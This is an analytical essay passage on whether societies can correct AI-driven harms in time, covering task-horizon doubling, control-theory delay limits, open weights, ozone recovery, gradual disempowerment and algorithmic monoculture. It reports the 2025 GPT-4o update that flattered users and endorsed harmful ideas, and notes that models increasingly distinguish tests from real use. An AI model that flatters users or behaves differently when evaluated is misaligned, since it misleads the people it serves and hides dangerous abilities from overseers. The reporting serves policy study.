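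At the measured doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of AI models, or the length of tasks they can do, would double ten times in three years. That 1,024-fold increase would take it from 27 hours to about 27,600 hours, or fourteen years of full-time work. This projection assumes that a trend from a few years continues far beyond any task METR has tested. The doubling time has already changed once, and at the old seven-month rate the time horizon would double only about five times in three years, a 35-fold increase. Even if models could do fourteen-year tasks, the projection would not show how many companies were using them for such work.

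A legislature most needs to know how fast the harm is growing. Suppose the share of workers who have lost their jobs to AI doubles at regular intervals, officials become sure of the problem when it reaches 1%, and the unemployment fund fails at 10%. Going from 1% to 10% takes about 3.3 doublings. If the share doubles every year, officials have about 40 months to respond. A law that took 39 months, as the AI Act did, would leave almost no time to put it into effect. If the share doubles every six months, the fund fails after about 20 months, when such a law would be about half finished.

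If better data let officials recognize the problem at 0.5% instead of 1%, they would gain only one doubling, which is a year in the slower case and six months in the faster one. If Parliament passed a law with an automatic trigger in advance, that would save most of the 39 months in either case.

### Where institutions are already too slow

The evidence does not show that legislatures are already too late to respond to AI's effects on employment. The measured job losses are small enough for ordinary reform, and the pandemic relief law shows that Congress can pay people quickly when it agrees to. Noticing the losses is harder, because unemployment claims hardly rise when firms stop hiring without laying anyone off. If the missing white-collar jobs are an early effect of AI, unemployment claims would have failed to reveal it for more than three years.

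Courts are already too slow to set the rules of competition in AI markets by themselves. The antitrust case against Google took nearly five years from lawsuit to remedy, while AI companies can gain or lose their lead in months. Courts can still compensate people for past harm, and their rulings may deter other companies, but they can't be the main way a society finds out which business practices are damaging and stops them in time.

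In computer security, large organizations can respond within days, but poorly defended hospitals, schools and small agencies install fixes late. Their delay becomes more dangerous as attackers need less time to turn a published fix into a working attack.

Governments are too slow in overseeing the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They report that most efforts to manage the risks remain voluntary, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Official evidence also goes out of date quickly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the figure in an annual report will be about a tenth of the current one when the next edition appears.

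Even evaluators with unusual access can learn of a change late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks and about one doubling later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If a legislature started work on a law like the AI Act the day the review came out, and took as long as the AI Act did, the law would come into force in February 2030.

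## Whether speed, scale or irreversibility is what defeats correction

Speed, scale and irreversibility each hinder reform in a different way, and a harm can have one of these properties without the others, although warnings about AI often treat them as one problem. A late correction can still succeed if the harm grows slowly or is easy to repair.

Speed is how quickly a harm grows compared with how quickly people respond. Reformers can calculate it by dividing their response time by the time the harm takes to double. Scale is the share of the people the harm could reach who have been affected when a correction takes effect. Reversibility depends on whether people can stop the cause and how much of the damage they can repair. Reformers can estimate what share of the damage would remain ten years after they withdrew a measure, and what the repair would cost.

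If a ministry sets the contribution rate for its unemployment fund too high, the mistake affects every worker in the country, but the ministry can cut the rate next month and refund the money. Mistakenly closing the only hospital in a small town affects few people, but the doctors move away and reopening may take years.

### A faulty update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an updated version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users, of whom about 500 million were active, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The new version flattered people, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that there was a problem with the model's behavior. That night it changed the instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about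 a day. The whole response took roughly five days, including about three to notice the problem.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and trusted the favorable numbers. A small trial works only if it measures the right thing, and this one measured approval, which flattery tends to win.

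The update also combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Popper's advice to change one thing at a time is therefore harder to follow than it sounds, because reformers can test each measure separately and still not know what the measures will do when introduced together.

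Correction succeeded mainly because OpenAI ran every copy of the model and had kept the old version. It could withdraw the model before working out why it flattered people. Reversibility is a great advantage when change is fast, because reformers can undo a mistake first and investigate it afterward.

It probably also helped that the change was sudden, because users could compare the model's answers with those of the week before. If the model had become slightly more flattering every month for three years, they might have got used to it.

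OpenAI could not undo all the effects of its ChatGPT update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that the updated model endorsed harmful ideas. If someone stopped taking medicine that weekend because ChatGPT approved, restoring the old model on Tuesday did not repair any resulting harm.

### A model nobody can recall

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that a developer could not have rolled back such a model the way OpenAI rolled back its own.

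For example, the company Runway published the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that the dataset used to train it included links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that websites stop distributing models based on that version where feasible. Runway removed its copy from the site Hugging Face in 2024, but by then other people had copied the model and built new versions from it.

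The problem went unnoticed for fourteen months, but discovering it much sooner would not have made a recall possible. Once a few hundred strangers have a file, its developer depends on all of them to delete it, and faster institutions can't remove that dependence.

A developer can still publish a corrected model, and many users will switch to it, such as a shop whose customer-service model flatters people too much. But a fraudster who likes the old model because it has no safeguards will keep using it. The danger therefore depends mostly on whether society could recover from the worst thing a determined person could do with the old model.

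Publishing weights also has benefits, since outside researchers can inspect the model and users don't depend on one company. A developer who wants those benefits could first offer the model for six months through a service it controls, because it can publish the weights at any time but can't recall them afterwards.

### Chemicals that outlast their ban

Rich countries had almost stopped making the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 1996, but the ozone layer will take decades to recover. One of them, CFC-12, stays in the atmosphere for about a century on average. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a statement from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, levels of these chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since declined by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole. According to the 2022 scientific assessment,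 if current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

Governments responded slowly and the harm reached the whole planet, but correction still worked because the damage built up slowly, fairly few companies made the chemicals, and those companies could develop substitutes. Governments could also stop the cause long before anyone could repair the effects.

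Even a successful correction can be hard to recognize. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and reached 10.5 million square miles on September 18, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Someone who saw only those two years might think the ozone treaty had stopped working. NOAA (2026), which measures the hole with NASA, attributes the 2026 hole's size to the weather and says the long-term recovery is on track.

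Scientists can tell whether a bad result reflects the weather or a failed policy because they have decades of measurements. Officials judging a new AI law won't have a comparable record if the technology changes completely every three years.

Monitoring also helps governments catch violations. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although the treaty had banned its production worldwide by 2010. Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. But Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery. Governments may be tempted to stop measuring a problem once they think they have solved it.

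### How long a delay a growing harm allows

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots, offers a simple model of late correction. It is only an illustration, since societies are not machines. Let the harm be whatever exceeds the level people accept, and suppose that officials react in proportion to what they observed some time ago:

yearly change in harm = r × (harm now) − k × (harm d years ago)

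Here r is the rate at which the harm grows by itself, k is how strongly officials react, and d is the delay in years. Without delay, officials succeed whenever k is greater than r. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) show in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that no value of k works if r × d is 1 or more.

A harm that grows at rate r doubles every 0.69/r years, so the longest tolerable delay, 1/r years, is about 1.44 doubling times. If the harm doubles every year, officials must respond within about 17 months. If they need three years, the harm must take at least 25 months to double. The EU AI Act took 53 months from white paper to entry into force, which would be fast enough only for a harm that took about three years or longer to double.

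Officials who react more strongly to make up for a delay can overcorrect. Suppose the harm doubles yearly and they work from three-year-old figures. They see only an eighth of the present harm, so just to stop its growth they must react more than eight times as strongly to what they see as they would to current figures. When the harm falls, they go on reacting to the old, high figures for another three years. A tax on automation meant to save jobs might stay at its crisis level long after employers had started hiring again, and cause a new slump. Officials would then overreact to the slump, and each swing would be larger than the last.

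A stronger reaction therefore shortens the delay officials can allow. For a harm that doubles yearly, Kunisch and Rodrigues's formula lowers the limit from 17 months to about 10 if the reaction is twice as strong as the growth rate, and to about six if it is four times as strong.

Engineers also leave a margin for error. In *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) uses the example of balancing a stick upright. The growth rate of the tilt multiplied by the delay in responding should stay below about 0.33 so that small errors don't upset the balance. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so a person with a nerve delay of 0.07 seconds can reliably balance only a stick longer than about half a meter. A camera-guided machine with a delay of 0.02 seconds can balance one of four centimeters.

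The table applies these limits to a growing social harm.

| Time the harm takes to double | Longest delay in theory | Longest delay if the reaction is twice the growth rate | Longest delay with Åström's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| 2 years | 35 months | 21 months | 11 months |
| 5 years | 87 months | 52 months | 29 months |

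With that margin, a government that needs three years could safely handle only harms that take more than six years to double.

More elaborate rules can do somewhat better than a simple proportional reaction. Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, studied fixed linear rules that must work for every delay up to some maximum, and proved that this maximum is always finite for a harm that grows by itself. In the simplest case it is 2/r, or about 2.9 doubling times. A disturbance that fades without help has no such limit, so even a very slow government can survive it.

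Prediction is the way around the limit. Kunisch and Rodrigues base today's action on a forecast of conditions when it will take effect, allowing for earlier measures that have not yet taken effect. With an accurate model and a known delay, this can work however long the delay is. But officials must know how fast the harm will grow and what their measures will do, and Popper doubted that planners had such knowledge. Small errors also grow quickly. If officials think a harm doubles every twelve months but it doubles every nine, they will expect it to grow eightfold in three years when it will grow sixteenfold.

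Central banks already work this way, because a change in interest rates takes a year or more to have its full effect on prices. In December 2021, the typical forecast among US Federal Reserve policymakers was that prices would rise 2.6% in 2022. By the same measure they rose nearly 6%, and the Fed had to raise rates very quickly to catch up. The forecast was wrong despite decades of data on a fairly familiar economy. Forecasts about an economy full of AI workers would be based on much less data, so governments should rely on them only months ahead, rather than years.

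The model leaves out, among other things, that real harms stop growing when there is nobody left to affect, and that officials can sometimes remove a cause instead of countering its effects, as OpenAI did. The model fits best when the cause is spread among millions of people or firms and nobody can switch it off.

### Paying to keep a choice open

If people can't reverse a step, it may be worth giving up some benefit to delay it. In "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterward. They found that even someone who doesn't mind risk should be more reluctant to develop it if better information may arrive later.

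Suppose a country is thinking of closing its teacher-training colleges because AI tutors seem to work well. Keeping the colleges open would cost $10 billion over the next five years and $30 billion after that. There is a 20% chance that the tutors are bad for children, and after five years everyone will know whether they are. If the tutors are bad and the colleges have closed, the country will suffer $100 billion of damage that it could have avoided by keeping the colleges open.

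Closing the colleges now costs $20 billion on average, because there is a 20% chance that it costs $100 billion. Keeping them permanently costs $40 billion, so a government that compared only these two policies would close them. But keeping them for five years and then deciding is cheaper than either. It costs $10 billion for certain, with a 20% chance of another $30 billion, for an average of $16 billion.

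The advantage comes entirely from learning. If the government learned nothing in the five years, it would pay $10 billion and then face the same gamble, for an average cost of $30 billion. The $14 billion difference between $30 billion and $16 billion is the option value, which is the value of choosing after learning instead of before.

The answer also depends on how easily the closures can be reversed. If the government could reopen the colleges in time for $15 billion, closing them now would cost only $9 billion on average and would be the best choice. Reformers can therefore move faster if they make a step easier to reverse, for instance by keeping a few colleges open and paying retired teachers to stay on a reserve list.

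Option value does not always favor delay, because waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a regulator holds back a good cancer drug for a year, approving it later does not help the patients who died in the meantime. The value of waiting also depends on whether people learn about a harm while they wait, which is partly why Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model of AI adoption and Gans's model reach different conclusions.

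Reversibility can change over time as well. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, notes that lock-in often depends less on a technology being better than on coordination, money already spent and settled routines. His main example is railway gauges, the distance between the rails. Railroads in the American South used a wider gauge than most northern lines, and a southern company that changed alone would have cut itself off from its neighbors. In 1886 the companies agreed on a date, prepared for months, and moved one rail on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. By acting together, they reversed a standard that had seemed permanent. A government can similarly make its AI contracts easier to leave by requiring every supplier to store records in a format that other suppliers' systems can use.

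### Whether those harmed can still force a change

The dockers in the unemployment example got the rules changed after they complained. The government could have understood their complaint and still ignored it, but it had good reasons to respond, since dockers could vote and could stop the country's trade by going on strike. Correction therefore has a fourth condition, that the people a measure harms can still force those in charge to change it. Their power to do so can be judged roughly by asking what they could withhold, such as work, taxes, votes or obedience, and how much that would hurt the people in charge.

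*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could destroy people's power to keep institutions working for them, even if it improves slowly and never rebels. The paper traces this power both to deliberate acts, such as voting or boycotting a company, and to institutions' need for people. Governments pay for schools, for example, partly because they want skilled workers to tax. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

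A country that gets most of its income from AI has been compared to a "rentier state", which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil. The government of a rentier state has less need of its citizens' work and taxes, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Any government could be in that position if AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing.

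The obvious remedies may make things worse. If the government taxes AI profits and pays every household an income, it prevents poverty, but people then depend for their living on a government that needs very little from them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because citizens have given up economic power and must rely entirely on political power for protection.

This argument also applies when change is slow. If a port replaces 3% of its original workforce every year, a strike in the first year can close it. After thirty years, only a tenth of the dockers remain and a strike stops almost nothing, although no single year looked like a turning point. The dockers can still complain, officials have excellent data, and everyone has had plenty of time, but Popper's method fails because nobody with power has to act on what they learn.

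Jedlička replies that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out resistance, which would slow it down. People who lose work or status organize, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812. Today's threatened workers are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. Jedlička also thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely because he expects countries to diverge. The European Union, for example, might cushion job losses better than the United States.

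This is a good reply about the next several years. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America, which represents American screenwriters, won limits on studios' use of AI after a strike of nearly five months. But the strike worked because studios still needed writers. The Luddites had less success. The British government sent thousands of troops against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička shows that people will probably resist, but not that they will win once employers and armies no longer need them.

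Elections give a better reason for hope, because votes can protect people who have little economic power. Pensioners do little paid work, but governments in most democracies are afraid to cut pensions because pensioners vote. Norway has had vast oil revenue since the 1970s and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. But Norway's government still relies on human officials, judges and soldiers who would refuse to help it cancel an election. Replacing those people with AI may be the most dangerous step, more dangerous than replacing office workers.

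Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. Those figures would help only if people acted on them early, while they could still strike, withhold taxes or vote a government out. A legislature could decide now that human officers must command the police and human judges must hear challenges to elections, which would require little change while people still do those jobs.

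### Which harms piecemeal reform can handle

The table shows how these properties combine.

| Kind of harm | Example | Can piecemeal reform handle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and widespread, but someone can stop the cause | The GPT-4o update | Yes, if the old version still exists and complaints get through |
| Slow and global, with damage that takes decades to heal | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Yes, if governments act before the damage is severe |
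| Fast, with causes spread among many people | Job losses that double every year | Only if the response is much shorter than the doubling time, or officials can predict well |
| Impossible to withdraw, but people can recover from the worst result | Published weights of a model that helps write spam | Mostly, by improving defenses |
| Impossible to withdraw, with a worst result nobody could repair | Published weights of a model that helps make a pandemic virus | No, because people must decide before the release |
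| Any speed, after those harmed have lost the power to force a change | A fully automated army and police force | Only if those in charge choose to allow it |

Scale alone rarely prevents correction. If one company controls the cause of a mistake that reaches 500 million people, it can undo the mistake in days. Scale does the most damage when people can't repair the harm, because no unharmed region is left to help the others recover.

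Speed defeats correction when a harm keeps growing and nobody can switch it off. Governments then need to respond faster, slow the harm's growth or prepare a response in advance. Irreversibility is harder to deal with, because acting quickly afterward cannot recall a published file or revive a dead patient. But it rules out trial and error only where a single mistake could be catastrophic, because people can learn a great deal from small irreversible mistakes.

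Piecemeal reform therefore remains possible for most of what governments do, including taxes, benefits, school rules and the ordinary regulation of AI products. People need to settle a much smaller set of questions beforehand, including whether to release models that could help cause a pandemic and whether to give AI systems control of the army.

It is hard to know in advance whether a new decision can be reversed. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and it was fortunate that the mistake was easy to reverse. When nobody knows how much harm a new system could do, its developer should keep the ability to withdraw it until ordinary use has made the risk clearer.

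## Whether societies will still run different experiments side by side

A mistake is easier to recognize and repair when some places haven't made it. If one region closes its teacher-training colleges and its neighbor keeps them, people can compare the results, and the neighbor can lend teachers if the closures go badly. Trying different policies in different places at the same time could therefore make up for some of the time lost to rapid change, but only if places keep doing things differently, and AI could make them more alike.

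### Ten places in one year

Popper's method needs repeated trials. A country that tests one rule a year for its unemployment fund needs ten years for ten trials, and by then the economy may have changed too much for the first results to apply. Ten regions that each test a different rule can run the same ten trials in one year.

The regions also go through the same changes at the same time. If robots make housing cheap everywhere, evictions fall in all ten regions, but officials can still compare regions that have the new rule with those that don't. A country that compares this year with last year can't tell how much of the fall is due to the rule and how much to the robots.

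If ten regions each tried a different rule, it would be hard to tell whether a good result came from the rule or from the region. It would be more reliable to test one new rule in five regions chosen by lot while the other five keep the old one. If the rule made no difference, all five regions with it would do better than all five without it in only one of the 252 possible draws. Slow effects, such as those of AI tutors on children, would still take just as long to appear in parallel trials.

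In the early 1990s, the United States federal government let dozens of states try their own welfare rules, such as limits on how long a family could receive benefits. It usually required them to keep some randomly chosen families under the old rules for comparison. In 1996 Congress replaced the national program before researchers had finished many of the evaluations.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan 2026) gives a mathematical reason to keep trials separate for a while. In its model, people choose one after another between two options, and each picks the one with the better record so far. Suppose the options are two retraining courses for bookkeepers, and the better course has an unlucky first class. If everyone consults one national record, people may stop choosing that course, and then nobody adds the results that would correct its record. If ten regions keep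 separate records, the better course will probably not be unlucky in all of them. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough run, separate groups identify the better option more often than one group with a shared record. A region should therefore publish its results, but it shouldn't abandon its own trial just because another region had a good first month.

### When a better algorithm leaves its users worse off

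Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar AI systems, so their errors coincide. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy everything if all farmers plant the same variety of a crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that both firms can buy. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

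In a simplified example of how this can go wrong, each firm's recruiters rank the one outstanding candidate first 60% of the time and otherwise overlook her, while the algorithm ranks her first 80% of the time.

| Method | Firm 1's chance of hiring her | Firm 2's chance of hiring her | Chance that one of them does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, Firm 2 uses recruiters | 56% | 36% | 92% |
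| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

If Firm 2 uses recruiters, buying the algorithm raises Firm 1's chance from 42% to 56%. If Firm 1 already has the algorithm, buying it raises Firm 2's chance from 36% to 40%. Both firms therefore buy it, and both end up slightly worse off than when they used recruiters. When the algorithm overlooks the candidate, neither firm has a separate judgment that could correct the mistake.

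Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that for any level of recruiter accuracy, some more accurate algorithm will create this trap. Their proof assumes that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. It also assumes that the second firm to hire does better when the first used a less accurate method.

The loss from monoculture in hiring is usually modest. Hedden and Raghavan (a co-author of the 2021 paper) cite a later result that, when firms can choose their own methods, monoculture at worst halves the total benefit and usually does much less damage. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to gravely threaten overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

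The loss could be larger in public policy. Two firms can't hire the same person, so even firms that rank candidates identically must choose different people. But any number of governments can adopt the policy that a shared AI system recommends. They can also all copy a policy that succeeds elsewhere, which gives each a reason to leave the experimenting to others.

### How alike AI systems are

Governments that buy AI from different companies may still get the same mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) studied cases where every system fails the same person, such as when every employer's software rejects the same applicant. They compared the rate of these failures with the rate expected if the systems failed independently. Shared training data reliably made such failures more common. A shared foundation model, a large general model that developers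 adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon on eleven datasets of text, images and speech. On one dataset of about 15,000 photographs of faces, three systems for recognizing emotions were wrong 28%, 34% and 39% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong about the same photograph 3.8% of the time, but this happened 15.2% of the time. When a system improved, only about 10% of its gains were on cases that every competitor also got wrong, though these made up 27% of the cases on which it could have improved.

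Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers, when two models were both wrong they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, although this may be partly because some wrong answers are nearly right.

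Kim and colleagues also simulated job markets in which up to twenty firms each used AI to choose a quarter of the applicants for interviews. If twenty firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a random mix of language models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

Forecasting matters more directly to governments, which have to predict what a policy will do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. At that level, averaging the three forecasts reduces error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event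 would happen, which would be a serious fault in a system that advises ministers on whether a reform will succeed.

Spiro cites earlier research that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the models are now old. Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters, but the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

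Evidence that AI makes people's ideas more alike is weaker. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave more than seventy models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. On a scale where unrelated answers scored 0.1 to 0.2, answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. But two answers to one request will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of such pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the earlier team's threshold for near-identical answers. The original pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. In a new test of fifteen models, about 80% of the answers compared time to a river. Neither team collected answers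 from people, who may often make the same comparison.

AI can also make work look more alike than it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied contests on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to solve data problems. AI assistants appeared to make coding style more uniform while leaving the approaches to the problems diverse. Draft laws written with AI could similarly share phrasing but propose different policies.

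When many others make the same choice, people often choose something different, and AI systems may be worse at this. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment with games in which players could earn more by differing from one another. People chose different options, while language models stayed as similar as before. But in the paper's own simulated freight market, where prices, capacity and ratings responded to what the AI systems did, the systems began in extreme agreement, and whether it lasted depended on the market's institutions. A government that wants variety could therefore reward it, for example by paying more for research on neglected policies.

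### Between six in a million and 30%

Suppose ten jurisdictions each adopt a policy that has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all ten fail about six times in a million. If all ten policies depend on one AI system and fail exactly when it does, they all fail 30% of the time. Each government faces a 30% risk either way, so none would notice the difference by looking only at its own policy.

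Real cases fall between these extremes, but even a small shared risk greatly increases the chance of failing together. Suppose the ten governments buy different systems, but there is a 1% chance that a flaw in shared training data ruins all of them. All ten then fail together at least 1% of the time, about 1,700 times as often as if their failures were independent.

The face photographs give a rough idea of how much errors overlap in practice. If the errors had overlapped completely, all three systems would have been wrong together 28% of the time, the error rate of the best one. The actual figure is nearly halfway between that and the figure for independent errors. By the same calculation, nine of the eleven data sets fall between about a third and three-fifths of the way from independent errors to complete overlap. These tests measure single answers, though. Policies also fail for reasons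 unrelated to AI, such as a strike or a badly run office, and those failures would remain largely independent.

### Rules that still differ

As of late 2026, governments' rules on AI vary widely. The European Union has one broad law with stricter requirements for riskier uses. China has issued separate rules for particular technologies, including recommendation algorithms and chatbots, and has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The United States has no comparable federal law and leaves much of AI regulation to its states.

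These differences limit the harm from a bad rule, because the United States and China need not repeat the European Union's mistakes. They are less useful for learning which rules work. If fraud with fake videos fell in China, the cause might be the labels, but it might also be China's policing or its control of the internet. Chinese censorship also makes it harder for outsiders to hear complaints about the rules. American states are easier to compare because they share a currency, a language and most of their federal law.

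As of late November 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of federal attempts to override them without Congress. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

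Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had decided the matter and shortly before the law was due to take effect, the state replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notifying people. State politicians had doubted the original from the start, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for the change. Nobody will now learn from Colorado whether the original law's safety and testing requirements would have worked.

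The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), but only those related to AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). The bill itself would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. On November 19 Trahan called instead for a federal minimum, which would let states keep stronger rules.

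A federal minimum would still prevent some experiments, because no state could test whether a lighter rule works equally well. But uniform incident reporting does little harm and may even help. If every state counts AI failures the same way, researchers can more easily compare states with different rules about using AI.

Local governments are trying an even wider range of rules. On November 3, 2026, American voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The measures they approved included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026). Grove City, Ohio, will require a vote on very large projects, and Perry, Ohio, will require financial guarantees from developers who want certain tax breaks. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters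 sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the results to concerns about electricity costs, local control and the speed of construction.

These towns could learn a good deal from one another about jobs, noise and tax revenue. Electricity prices will be harder to study, because a data center in one town can raise bills in another that banned them if both towns are on the same grid. Researchers also often compare towns that narrowly passed a measure with similar towns that narrowly rejected it, which is hard to do here because almost every town chose limits.

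### Different rules and the same AI

Different rules don't guarantee different AI systems. People in a town that bans data centers can still use the same chatbot as everyone else. Suppose ten countries have different unemployment laws but use the same AI system to decide claims. If the system misreads the records of people who work scattered weeks, as dockers do, all ten countries will wrongly deny their claims. Comparing the countries won't reveal the fault, because they all share it.

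If the ten countries instead had one law and ten AI systems, they could find a faulty system by giving all ten the same claims and looking for disagreements. But they couldn't learn whether a different law would be better.

A shared AI system can also make countries' laws more alike. If ten countries' ministries ask the same model for a first draft, they may all end up editing the same proposal. If they then use that model to evaluate the results, they may all miss the same problems.

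### When sharing is better

A shared system is easier to repair, as OpenAI showed when it quickly withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find when everyone's results depend on one algorithm, because investigators don't have to work out how dozens of systems interact.

They also reject the common objection that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one whether employers use one algorithm or ninety. Similarity also had some advantages in the simulations by Kim and colleagues. Applicants who got jobs came closest to their first choice when every firm used the same model, and firms made the best hires when they all used the newest models, which made similar errors but were more accurate. But the argument that monoculture shuts out no more people depends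 on a fixed number of jobs. Unemployment offices don't have a fixed number of claims to approve, so if every office uses the same faulty system, more people go without money.

Sharing an estimate can even preserve the benefits of variety if the estimate combines independent ones. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates and found that firms hired best when they all used the average of their independent estimates. They did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all used a single ordinary estimate. A government could similarly combine forecasts from several models. But somebody has to keep producing independent estimates, which becomes harder to justify once everyone relies on the average.

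A single model can also give varied results, depending on how it is adapted and instructed. Bommasani and colleagues found that failures were less uniform when developers retrained a whole foundation model for each task than when they trained only a small final layer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably produced more varied answers. A ministry might therefore get more variety by asking one model for proposals from five different starting points than by asking five models the same question.

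Relying on human experts instead of a shared AI system may not produce much diversity either. Toups and colleagues compared AI systems for diagnosing skin disease with certified dermatologists, and found that the dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped more than the AI systems' did.

Finally, some experiments affect people outside the place that runs them. California gives AI developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while New York's law allows 72 hours. Both laws cover the same few companies, which will probably meet the shorter deadline in both states. If they do, comparing the two states will reveal little about the effects of a longer deadline.

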